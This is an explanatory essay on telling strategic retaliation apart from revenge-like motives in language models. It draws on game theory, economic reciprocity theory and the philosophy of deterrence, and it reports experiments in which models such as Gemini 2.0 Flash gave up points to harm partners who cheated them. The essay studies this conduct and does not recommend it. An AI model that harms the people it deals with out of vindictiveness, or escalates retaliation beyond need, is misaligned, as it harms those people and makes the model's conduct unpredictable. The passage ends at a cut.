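# Telling strategic retaliation from revenge in the behaviour of language models

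## What is the difference between strategic retaliation and revenge, and can a model have either?

Retaliation is harm done in return for harm received. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats it mainly as a way to deter cheating. In ordinary usage, revenge is retaliation that the avenger wants for its own sake. The distinction goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who described revenge that isn't meant to set an example or bring some future benefit as "glorying in the hurt of another, tending to no end" (quoted in Rosebury, *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, 2009). Researchers have begun to ask which of the two they see in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models now take part in games and negotiations where a partner can cheat them and they can retaliate.

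Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave eight models a game of this kind. The model and a partner each start with 100 points, and each can give 50 to the other, who receives double. Li and Shirado told the model that it had given its 50 points and the partner had given none, although the model never made that choice itself. This leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to remove the points in all 100 runs, and OpenAI's o1 did so in 4.

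Giving up 6 points to make the partner lose some leaves the model with 44 points instead of 50, so a player who cared only about the points in this game would never do it. But the prompt describes future interaction as "uncertain". If the two may meet again, the sacrifice could be worthwhile because it might lead the partner to give next time. If they never will, it only makes the partner worse off.

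### One act, five motives

Strategic retaliation is harming someone who has harmed you because you expect it to improve how they, or others, behave later. Economists call the wider pattern instrumental reciprocity. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, contrasts it with intrinsic reciprocity, in which an unkind act changes what the injured person wants, so that they are willing to give something up to make the other person lose. To tell the two apart, suppose a player can give up 6 points to make its partner lose 30, but neither the partner nor anyone else will ever learn of the loss. A purely strategic player would keep its 6 points, because hidden punishment can't change how anyone behaves later. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested people with this kind of hidden punishment, arranging the payments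 so that the target could not work out from his final sum whether anyone had punished him.

A player with a revenge-like motive is disposed to harm a wrongdoer, at some loss to itself, even when the harm cannot change anyone's later behaviour. This definition concerns only the player's choices and does not imply that it feels anger or satisfaction.

Spite is a disposition to harm others, even when doing so leaves one worse off, whether or not they did anything wrong. Suppose a coin flip, rather than the partner, had withheld the 50 points. A spiteful player would have as much reason to harm the partner as before, even though there would be no wrong to avenge. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, made a similar comparison with people. Participants could cancel an $8 to $2 split in the other player's favour, leaving both with nothing. When the other player had chosen the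 split, 8 of 39 cancelled it. When a coin had chosen it, 3 of 13 did. The second group was small, but the rates, 21% and 23%, give no sign that the wrong made any difference. Without the coin-flip group, the cancellations in the first group could easily have been mistaken for revenge.

Someone who cancels a split chosen by a coin may also simply dislike unequal outcomes. In the opening game, the partner is 150 points ahead, and the punishment cuts the lead to 126. If spending 6 points removed only 6 of the partner's, the lead would stay at 150 whether or not the model punished. A player who wanted to narrow the gap would then have no reason to punish. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) used a one-for-one ratio for this purpose.

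Finally, norm enforcement means punishing someone for breaking a rule, whoever the victim was. Li and Shirado also ran a game in which one participant takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model observes this unharmed and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. A norm enforcer punishes the taker as readily as if it were the victim itself, whereas revenge usually requires some tie to the person wronged.

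| Motive | The partner never learns of the punishment | A coin withheld the points | 6 points remove only 6 | The partner cheated a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic retaliation | stops | stops | continues if so small a loss still deters | continues if it protects the model later |
| Revenge-like motive | continues | stops | continues | weakens or stops |
| Spite | continues | continues | continues, unless the aim is to gain on the partner | continues |
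| Dislike of unequal outcomes | continues | continues | stops | continues while the cheat is ahead |
| Norm enforcement | continues, unless the aim is to teach the rule | stops | continues | continues |

No single column isolates revenge. Secrecy removes the strategic motive but can leave the other four, so a model that punishes in secret may be vengeful, spiteful, egalitarian or strict about rules. An experimenter needs to run several of these versions on the same model to distinguish the revenge-like row from the others.

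The original papers sometimes use different terms. Falk and colleagues call the desire to harm people who acted unfairly "retaliation", Crockett and colleagues speak of "retribution", and Rosebury reserves "spite" for vindictive pleasure in another's suffering.

### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

Many experiments on retaliation use a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points; if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

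In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Repetition changes the players' incentives because defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds if the other player responds to it.

Two strategies recur throughout the literature, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Suppose a partner defects in round three and cooperates in every other round. Tit-for-tat earns 3, 3, 0, 5 and then 3 again, because it punishes the defection once and then returns to cooperation. Grim trigger earns 3, 3, 0 and then 5 in every round for as long as the partner keeps cooperating.

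Neither strategy loses points in the round in which it punishes, because defecting always scores more than cooperating in that round. A defection that follows a defection may therefore be punishment, self-protection or greed, and the move alone is not enough to tell which. In the opening game, by contrast, the punisher loses 6 points immediately. In the dilemma, the punisher loses points later, if the partner defects in return. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they go on to exploit each other in alternate rounds, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

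A player can adopt grim trigger, which resembles a grudge, without wanting the partner to suffer, because the threat of endless defection may keep the partner cooperating. How much punishment such threats can justify depends on the discount factor δ. Whether to carry out a threat after it has failed is a separate question.

Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour because a strategic habit can persist where it has no use. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) reports an argument that people who reciprocate in a laboratory game with a known end may be applying strategies from ordinary life, where dealings seldom have one. Their apparent taste for repaying others would then be a selfish habit misapplied to the game. A model trained on human writing could plausibly pick up the same habit and punish in the last round, when there is no later play to influence.

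### Nozick on revenge and retribution

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick instead contrasted revenge with retribution, which is punishment inflicted because the wrongdoer deserves it. Both look back at the offence, so neither is strategic in the sense above. Retribution is closest to norm enforcement that expects no benefit. Levy's *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* sets out Nozick's five distinctions between the two, four of which correspond to things an experimenter can vary.

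Retribution is a response to a wrong, whereas revenge may be a response to a mere injury or slight. An experiment could test for this difference by giving a model a partner who harmed it through a fair move, or who insulted it without reducing its score. Retribution is also limited by the seriousness of the wrong, while revenge need not be. To test for this limit, an experiment would have to let the model choose how many points to remove and vary how many the partner withheld. Li and Shirado's game cannot test for it because it offers only a yes-or-no choice.

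In Nozick's account, revenge is personal. The avenger acts because of what someone did to him, his father or his group. An experimenter can test a model for this by changing who the victim is, but the model's "self" in such a game is whatever part the prompt assigns to it. Lastly, revenge lacks generality. An avenger has no commitment to avenge every similar act, even every similar act against himself, while someone who imposes retribution accepts principles that cover like cases. An experimenter could test for this by repeating the game with new names and settings, but models answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so inconsistent punishment might reflect only that variation.

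The remaining distinction is about feeling. Nozick wrote that revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution involves either no emotion or pleasure at justice being done. The number of points a model gives up or removes cannot show whether it feels pleasure. Rosebury thinks Nozick is wrong about this even for people. A mother whose child was murdered may want only to end the murderer's existence, and take no pleasure in the act or in his pain. But Rosebury's own definition of revenge requires resentment, and nobody knows how to establish a model's feelings, if it has any. Dropping the pleasure requirement therefore doesn't make the full concept fit models. A model's choices can support the weaker claim that its behaviour is "revenge-like".

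Philosophers dispute the whole list. Levy objects that it may mark only a difference in words, because none of its five points rules out that the state could be as vengeful as the victim when it punishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) distinguishes retribution from revenge but grants that people may value retribution because they thirst for revenge. This dispute is about punishers' underlying motives, so an experimenter can measure whether a model's punishments are proportionate, personal or consistent without settling it.

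### What "motive" can mean for a language model

Economists have long had to assign motives to people whose minds they cannot inspect. Sobel imagines Paul, an executive whose boss, Marsha, dismisses him after more than ten years. Paul responds by destroying company documents and sabotaging its files for six months. If he is protecting his future, for example by building a reputation as someone not to cross, he should sabotage less the older he is, because he has less future to protect, and he may want people to know who did it. If he is repaying an injury, his age should matter little and publicity should matter less, but whether Marsha had any choice should matter. Sobel concedes that an advocate of almost any approach can construct a "just-so" story to fit any single observation.

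On this reading, a motive is a pattern in how choices would change if circumstances changed, and the same definition works for a language model. A model has a revenge-like motive if it would still pay to harm a cheat when the punishment was hidden, but would stop when a coin flip was responsible. Because a model's answers vary, the pattern lies in how often it makes each choice. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a version of Flash built to reason at length before it answers, paid in 74 of 100 identical runs. The pattern describes a model in a particular setting, which includes the instructions that came with the task.

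In Li and Shirado's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up points to punish in 13 of 100 runs when it was the victim and in 98 of 100 when it was the onlooker. For o1, the count rose from 4 to 59. A model seeking revenge for its own losses should punish more often as the victim. The results look more like norm enforcement, which is how Li and Shirado interpret punishment in both games, but the two games differed in other ways. The onlooker saw someone take points, while the victim's partner only failed to give, and the onlooker still had 100 points to spend while the victim had 50. A proper test would change only who the victim was.

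Asking people why they punished someone is a poor way to learn their motives. Crockett and colleagues found that participants' reports of retributive motives did not correlate with how much retributive punishment they had inflicted.

A sceptic will say that this distinction doesn't apply to a language model, because a model only continues text. Its training data contain many stories in which people who were cheated get even, as well as the studies in which volunteers pay to punish. When a prompt describes a cheat and offers a penalty as "Option A", the model picks it because that is what usually comes next in such text. A related objection accepts that something in the exchange behaves vengefully but attributes the behaviour to a character. The prompt gives the model the role of a participant in a game, and that participant's grievance is no more the model's own than Hamlet's is the actor's.

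Either description may be right about the mechanism, but the pattern of behaviour remains. If a system reliably accepts a loss to harm whoever cheated it, even in secret and for no gain, then anyone who deals with it can expect that conduct. The partner loses the 30 points whether or not the model was playing a character when it took them. The functional reading concerns the choices themselves, so an account of what produces them does not refute it.

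The role-play objection does matter for how far the pattern extends. If a model's vengefulness vanishes once the prompt drops the word "game", or once the cheat is a supplier in an ordinary office task, then the pattern is specific to that prompt and predicts little beyond it. Experiments can test role-play as a rival explanation by changing the scenario and checking whether the model still punishes the cheat.

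## How much retaliation can strategy justify?

Retaliation can benefit a player only by influencing later behaviour, so the amount that strategy justifies depends on how likely the game is to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperating partner earns 5 points instead of 3. The threat of retaliation deters this if the player expects to lose at least those 2 extra points in later rounds.

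Suppose both players follow grim trigger. While they cooperate, each earns 3 points a round. Weighting each future round by the chance that it happens, cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, gives the general formula for this threshold, which is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection (5 − 1).

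Tit-for-tat is milder and deters defection only if the game is likely to last longer. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. The player gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection when 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 2/3. A game lasts two rounds on average at δ = 1/2 and three at δ = 2/3.

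### Threats that are not worth carrying out

A threat may deter a partner even if the victim would lose by carrying it out. Suppose both players follow tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 and one of them defects by mistake. A victim who retaliates earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, worth 5/(1 − δ²), or 26.3 points. If the victim forgives the defection, both go back to earning 3 a round, worth 30 points. Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only when δ is 2/3 or less. The threat deters only when δ is 2/3 or more, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

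Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if neither player could do better by departing from their own strategy after any history of play, even one the strategies would never produce. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

For grim trigger, the answer depends on whose defections trigger punishment. In one version, each player switches to permanent defection only when the other has defected, so the original offender will still cooperate in the next round. At δ = 0.9, the victim can then punish and earn 5 points followed by endless 1s, a discounted total of 14, or overlook the offence and earn 30. Magazinnik shows that this version is credible only at δ = 1/2. In another common version, any defection, including a player's own, makes both players defect for ever. The victim then expects the offender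 to defect whatever happens, so the threat is credible at every δ, because defecting in reply earns 1 instead of 0.

A small change also fixes tit-for-tat. In a strategy that Magazinnik takes from Milgrom, North and Weingast, the offender cooperates while the victim defects once, and then both return to cooperation. The victim earns 5 in the punishment round, more than by forgiving. The offender earns 0 in that round. Defecting again would earn 1 but delay the return to 3 points a round, so the offender is better off accepting the punishment when δ is at least 1/3. The threat still deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, and the victim now has a reason to carry it out at all those values.

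### The shortest punishment that deters

A punishment can last any number of rounds, from one to forever. Suppose a defection leads both players to defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. The offender loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection, scoring 1 instead of 3. At δ = 0.9, the expected loss is 1.8 points in the first punishment round and 1.62 in the second. One round is too little to outweigh a gain of 2 points from defecting, but two rounds are enough, with a total expected loss of 3.42.

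| δ | Offender's loss from 1 round | From 2 rounds | From 3 rounds | From permanent defection | Shortest punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.42 | 4.88 | 18 | 2 rounds |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.63 | 3.47 | 6 | 2 rounds |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 2.35 | 3 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | permanent, and only just |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | none |

A single round of mutual defection never deters with these payoffs, because 2δ is always less than 2. When the game is very likely to stop after each round, no amount of retaliation deters. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with these same payoffs and told the models that each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). Two rounds of mutual defection would deter in the first two settings, but no number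 of rounds would be enough in the third.

We can use the table to measure excess punishment. At δ = 0.9, the offender loses 18 points under permanent defection, when two rounds and a loss of 3.42 points would have been enough. The excess, from the third round onwards, is 14.58 points. The victim loses the same amount, because mutual defection lowers both players' earnings.

The size of the excess depends on which punishments are available. If the offender cooperates while the victim defects, as in the repaired tit-for-tat, the offender earns 0 instead of 3, and one round lowers its discounted payoff by 2.7 at δ = 0.9. One round is then enough, and a second would be excessive. An experimenter who calls a model's punishment excessive has to specify which kind of punishment the minimum refers to.

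### How much to forgive when players make mistakes

So far, every defection except one has been deliberate. If players sometimes defect by accident, or misread a partner's move, strict tit-for-tat does badly against itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a long game, two tit-for-tat players then average only as much as two players who choose at random, no matter how rare the errors are. With these payoffs, that is 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

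Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with probability q, its forgiveness rate. A higher q ends quarrels sooner but makes defection more tempting. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points and, with probability 1 − q, loses 3 in the next round. If another round is nearly certain, the expected loss of 3(1 − q) must be at least 2 to deter defection, so q can be at most 1/3.

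The general formula, which the encyclopedia credits to Molander (1985), takes the smaller of two limits on forgiveness. One is the 1/3 just derived. The other, 1/2 with these payoffs, stops a partner from profiting by defecting in every round. The entry gives the resulting rate as 25%, but its formula yields 1/3. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) reports that Nowak and Sigmund's work also yields 1/3. In their simulations, strategies multiplied according to their scores and every player made occasional errors. Tit-for-tat first drove out the exploiters, and a strategy that forgave about a third of defections then replaced it.

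When a game is expected to end sooner, a player can forgive fewer defections and still deter them. With δ included, the condition becomes 3δ(1 − q) ≥ 2, so the highest forgiveness rate that still deters is 26% at δ = 0.9, 11% at δ = 0.75 and zero at δ = 2/3. The generous tit-for-tat player in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments forgives 10% of defections. That is well below the limit in their longest games and close to it in their medium-length games.

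The one-third rate also depends on which players meet. Grim placed similar error-prone strategies on a grid, where players met only their neighbours and copied the most successful one. The favoured forgiveness rate rose to 2/3. At that rate, retaliation for a single defection takes only 1 point from the defector on average, so the strategy does not deter a partner from exploiting it now and then. It succeeds in Grim's model because of how strategies spread between neighbours. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) likewise find in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that players need to forgive more when they play several partners at once and events in one game affect their behaviour in another.

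But more noise does not always justify more forgiveness. As the error rate approaches one half, a partner's moves carry almost no information about what it intended or how it will respond, and the best reply is to defect every time. So a model that rarely forgives may be vindictive or may just expect many errors.

### When punishment has a price of its own

When punishment is a separate act with a price, as in Li and Shirado's game, its value to the punisher has three parts:

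**value of punishing = −c + δ·Δp·B + θ·h**

The punisher gives up c points and the wrongdoer loses h. The middle term is the strategic return, which is the chance of meeting again (δ) times the rise in the chance that the partner will then cooperate (Δp) times the value of that cooperation to the punisher (B). The last term is the revenge-like part, where θ is the weight the punisher puts on harm to someone who has wronged it. If θ = 0, the punisher cares only about its own points. If θ = 0.2, taking 5 points from a wrongdoer is worth as much to it as gaining 1 point.

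In Li and Shirado's game, c is 6, h is 30 and B, the value of a gift from the partner, is 100. If θ is zero and the two are almost certain to meet once more, punishing is worth −6 + 100Δp, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a gift by at least 6 percentage points. If they have only an even chance of meeting again, the required rise is 12 percentage points. If they may meet many times, with δ = 0.9 after each round, and the partner's change of behaviour lasts, the expected future gifts are worth up to 900 points, and a rise of less than one percentage point is enough.

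With no future, the middle term disappears and only θ can justify paying the cost of 6. This requires 30θ ≥ 6, so θ must be at least 0.2.

An experimenter cannot separate the two terms from a single decision to punish. A player with θ = 0.1 who expects a 3-point rise in the chance of a gift has as much reason to pay as a player with no revenge-like motive who expects a 6-point rise. To measure θ, the experimenter has to remove the strategic return and vary the price. If punishment is secret, a player who pays 6 to remove 30 but refuses to pay 15 for the same removal has a θ between 0.2 and 0.5, provided that other versions of the game have ruled out spite, norm enforcement and a dislike of unequal outcomes.

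The formula also complicates the earlier test for inequality, in which giving up 6 points removes only 6 from the other player. Punishing at that rate requires a θ of at least 1. A player with θ = 0.3 would punish at the five-for-one rate and stop at one-for-one, just like someone who only wanted to narrow the gap. If a player keeps punishing at one-for-one, that is good evidence that inequality isn't the only motive. A player who stops may still have a weak revenge-like motive.

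The 30-point penalty in this game is also too small to deter by itself. The partner saves 50 points by withholding the gift and loses 30 to the punishment, so they still come out 20 points ahead. A partner who considered only the penalty would withhold again. Any rise in cooperation would have to come from something else, such as the partner's fear that the model will stop giving too. If punishment is certain, the penalty has to exceed 50 points to deter by itself, and the punisher would give up a little over 10 points to impose it at the same rate. If the partner expects punishment only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 100. Penalties well beyond these levels would be excess punishment.

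Harsher punishment can also have little effect on cooperation. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, models a large population in which tit-for-tat players compete with players who always defect. Cooperation spreads once the share of cooperators passes a tipping point, but Kangas finds that increasing the penalty for defectors has sharply diminishing returns.

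### Where θ comes from in economic theory

The term θ·h simplifies ideas that economists developed to explain why people pay to reward kindness and punish unkindness. The closest match is in Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), which also uses the letter θ. In their model, a person gives some weight to another's payoff and reduces that weight by θ if the other has misbehaved. The weights on the person's own payoff and the other's add to one, so lowering one raises the other. Leaving aside the model's terms for inequality, paying 6 to remove 30 requires a θ of 0.25 on their scale, compared with 0.2 on the scale here.

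In Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff depends on how altruistic or spiteful the other player seems. People punish those they believe to be spiteful, and an unkind act matters because it reveals character. If a coin toss decided that the gift was withheld, the punisher would learn nothing about the partner and have no new reason to punish. The model also lets people differ in how altruistic or spiteful they are towards everyone, so it includes both general spite and a response to the particular partner.

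In Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), a player's response depends on what they believe the other player was trying to do. His measure of kindness is a proportion, so it does not grow with the stakes. If an experimenter multiplied every payoff by ten, a fixed θ would predict the same amount of punishment, but Rabin's model predicts less, because revenge would cost ten times as much and bring no more satisfaction. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004) extends this approach to games in which players take turns and revise their beliefs as they play. The weight a player puts on harming a partner rises with how unkind the partner seems to have been, so a worse offence can justify a larger sacrifice.

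These theories make different predictions about θ, which an experimenter can test by varying the stakes, the size of the wrong and the partner's apparent intentions. Only the simplest theory lets us treat an estimate of θ from a single game as a fixed trait of the punisher.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to fit a payoff function to language models. They had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a game in which each chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Their function also uses θ, but for almost the opposite quantity, an agent's concern for the other agents' profits. This θ falls to zero after a betrayal, which ends the agent's generosity but cannot make it give up profit to harm others. A separate term, γ, penalises differences in output and represents retaliation.

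In one test, with four of ten rounds left, the experimenters raised the opponent's output to 5.625, and the agent produced 5.0. Its most profitable output would have been about 4.7. Producing more than that lowered the agent's profit by about 0.1 and the opponent's by about 1.8, so even a small chance of restoring cooperation in the remaining rounds would have justified the loss. Yao and colleagues set γ to zero in the last round because the agents reasoned that punishment then has no future use. This rule fits a strategic motive, but the strategy may have come from the instructions, since the prompt that Yao and colleagues print for a companion game included an instruction to punish an opponent who exploited the agent.

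### Why severity alone proves nothing

Even permanent retaliation for one offence can be strategic. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against the others' worst treatment. In this dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. Two patient players can therefore sustain full cooperation, partial cooperation or lopsided arrangements, and they can support the same cooperation with two rounds of punishment, twenty rounds or permanent punishment.

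Harsh threats survive in these equilibria because a threat that works doesn't lower either player's payoff. If nobody makes mistakes and the threat of permanent defection keeps both players cooperating, neither has to carry it out, and both earn exactly what they would have earned under a threat to defect for two rounds.

Severe retaliation lowers payoffs when players make mistakes. Suppose that δ is 0.9, both players see every move, and each cooperating player has a 2% chance of defecting by accident in any round. If a defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection, each player can expect about 28.5 points over the game, ignoring further slips during the punishment. If it leads to permanent defection, each can expect about 24.6. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared limited retaliation with grim trigger in games where players revise their planned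 moves before a deadline. Its settings included a 2% error rate, and it similarly concluded that forgiveness helps players recover from errors and earn high payoffs.

Harsh equilibria can still survive noise. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated competition among simple strategies that sometimes erred. The population settled into one of a few stable states, including a cooperative mixture dominated by a forgiving strategy, universal defection, and grim trigger. A player surrounded by grim-trigger players would lose by being the only one to forgive.

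Different simulations also favour different strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tournaments by Linster, without errors in play, in which grim trigger generally grew to more than half the population. In simulations with errors by Nowak and Sigmund, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation. The dominant strategy in most of those runs repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When two players using this strategy meet, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. If models learned to play under conditions like Linster's, they could have picked up grim trigger because it worked well there.

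A player's beliefs about its partner matter just as much. The Δp of punishment is zero if the partner will defect regardless, but it may be large if the partner is testing for weakness. A player who has already punished several times without effect should lower its estimate of Δp. According to the encyclopedia, even a slight chance that the partner is not a perfectly rational defector can make cooperation worthwhile in a game of known length. A player's beliefs can therefore justify strategies that the simplest calculation rules out.

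Onlookers raise the return further. If ten other players watch a punishment and each may later deal with the punisher, the formula should include the gains from all ten. Suppose the punisher is sure to meet each onlooker once and could receive a gift worth 100 points each time. A punishment that costs 6 points then breaks even if it raises each onlooker's chance of giving by 0.6 percentage points, even if the wrongdoer never changes.

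Punishment is excessive when it goes beyond what would deter *given what the punisher knows*, but the prompts experimenters give models often leave out most of the information needed to calculate that amount. Li and Shirado's prompt left the future uncertain, so it doesn't determine the minimum punishment that would deter, because one reader could reasonably assume many future meetings and another none. Payne and Alloui-Cros stated the chance that the match would end, which fixes δ but not the model's beliefs about its partner.

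Hidden punishment after the last round avoids these difficulties. If the punisher knows that the game is over and that nobody will learn of the punishment, δ·Δp·B is zero regardless of which equilibrium the players were following.

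## Can it be rational to punish when nothing can be gained any more?

Once a game is over, a player who cares only about its own points has no reason to give up points to punish its partner. But the partner may have cooperated until then because it expected to be punished for cheating. A threat deters only people who believe it, and people who know the threatener well may believe it only if the threatener really would retaliate after the threat had failed, when retaliating would bring only losses.

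The standard example is nuclear war. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a superpower that relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent a surprise attack. It does not dare to bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose it. If its rival attacks anyway and destroys it, retaliation would kill many millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to end the human race. Kavka grants that retaliation would also punish the attacking leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but he considers the moral reasons against it conclusive.

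The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that deterrence requires the enemy to expect a "vindictive and irrational" response. Zagare (2023), who quotes him, objects that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself because it assumes that the same players are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others.

Suppose a defender loses 100 points if it is attacked and another 10 if it retaliates. The chance of an attack is 50% without a threat and 10% with a sincere one. The defender then expects to lose 50 points without the threat and 11 with it, so the threat is worth making. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only increases the loss from 100 points to 110.

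### When it is right to intend what it would be wrong to do

Kavka asks whether retaliation is morally right, as well as whether a rational person could intend it. His argument applies to what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation, in which a defender correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend a retaliation that would harm innocent people.
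2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. Both the offence and the retaliation would do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

He adds the moral premise that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries at most a small risk that they will do something inherently evil.

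The first paradox is that retaliating would be wrong, by the fourth condition, but forming the intention to retaliate is right, because it will very likely prevent a disaster. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka finds in Aquinas and Kant, among others. Kavka replies that the principle makes the morality of an intention depend only on the act intended. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and when it works, the intended act never happens.

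The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, and a rational person does not intend to act against reasons they see as conclusive. Someone who is both could pledge to retaliate, but would know that they had conclusive reasons to break the pledge. A vengeful person, who wants to punish serious offenders however much this harms others, can form the intention.

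This leads to the third paradox, that a good person may have a duty to corrupt himself. He might, for example, enter a re-education programme hoping to come out preferring retribution to innocent lives. Someone who is already vengeful may also have a duty not to reform.

Kavka distinguishes wanting to have an intention from wanting to carry it out, and this is his most useful point for inferring motives. The defender wants the intention to retaliate for its effect on the attacker, and may have no desire to act on it. A sincere threat is therefore poor evidence of a wish to harm. But his argument also implies that some defenders would have to acquire such a wish before they could threaten sincerely.

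### Can a good policy make a useless act rational?

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliation in such a case is rational. MacIntosh (1991) sets out the reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. A rational agent does what best serves its aims. Forming a sincere intention to retaliate does that, so forming it is rational. But nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform. So retaliating must be rational too, even though it serves none of the agent's aims when the time comes. On this view, we assess an agent's dispositions first, and an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was best to adopt.

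MacIntosh reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that accepts this view but uses it to argue against retaliation. A retaliatory disposition is best before an attack, but a non-retaliatory one is best afterwards, so a rational agent would switch and not retaliate. And if retaliating would be irrational, the agent could not rationally have intended it before the attack.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, argues instead that the two judgements can differ. Forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts at separate times, so it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate and irrational to act on it. In the numerical example, the threat saves the defender 39 points on average, but retaliating still wastes 10.

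Gauthier later gave up part of his defence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he tests whether you should carry out a commitment by asking whether you would then be better off than if you had never made it. He applies this test to a puzzle of Kavka's, in which someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and the payment depends only on the intention. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because you will still be better off than if you had never formed the intention. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass this test, because the defender who retaliates loses 110 points and would have lost at most 100 if it had never made the threat.

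For Gauthier, a general policy of making and enforcing threats can still be rational. His example is a firm that retaliates against competitors who cut their prices. Suppose each price cut costs the firm 100 and each retaliation costs it another 10. If five of its ten competitors would cut prices without the policy and only one does with it, the firm's losses fall from 500 to 110. Even after enforcing its one failed threat, the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy.

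If retaliating cost 1,000, the firm would lose 1,100 in total, and enforcing the threat would be irrational by the same test. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener, and he concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one. He also suspects that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, who might adopt a policy of never giving in.

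Lewis's objection applies to the policy as well, because the firm would save 10 points by ignoring the one price cut. Gauthier could answer that a firm prepared to ignore it never sincerely had the policy. The dispute makes little difference to predictions, because both philosophers would expect a firm with a sincere, settled policy to retaliate. They disagree only about whether the retaliation is rational.

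MacIntosh proposes that the agent should change what it wants. If preferring retaliation would prevent the attack, it is rational to acquire that preference, and retaliating is then rational because it satisfies the preference. Lewis considers a similar idea and replies that the new desire would clash with the agent's other desires, so satisfying it would be rational only in a minimal sense. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* raises the related possibility that a rational agent cannot want senseless and destructive revenge at all. If a rational agent can want it, then punishing for no further gain is rational for the same reason as buying a favourite meal, because it satisfies a desire.

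### Commitment through machines and tempers

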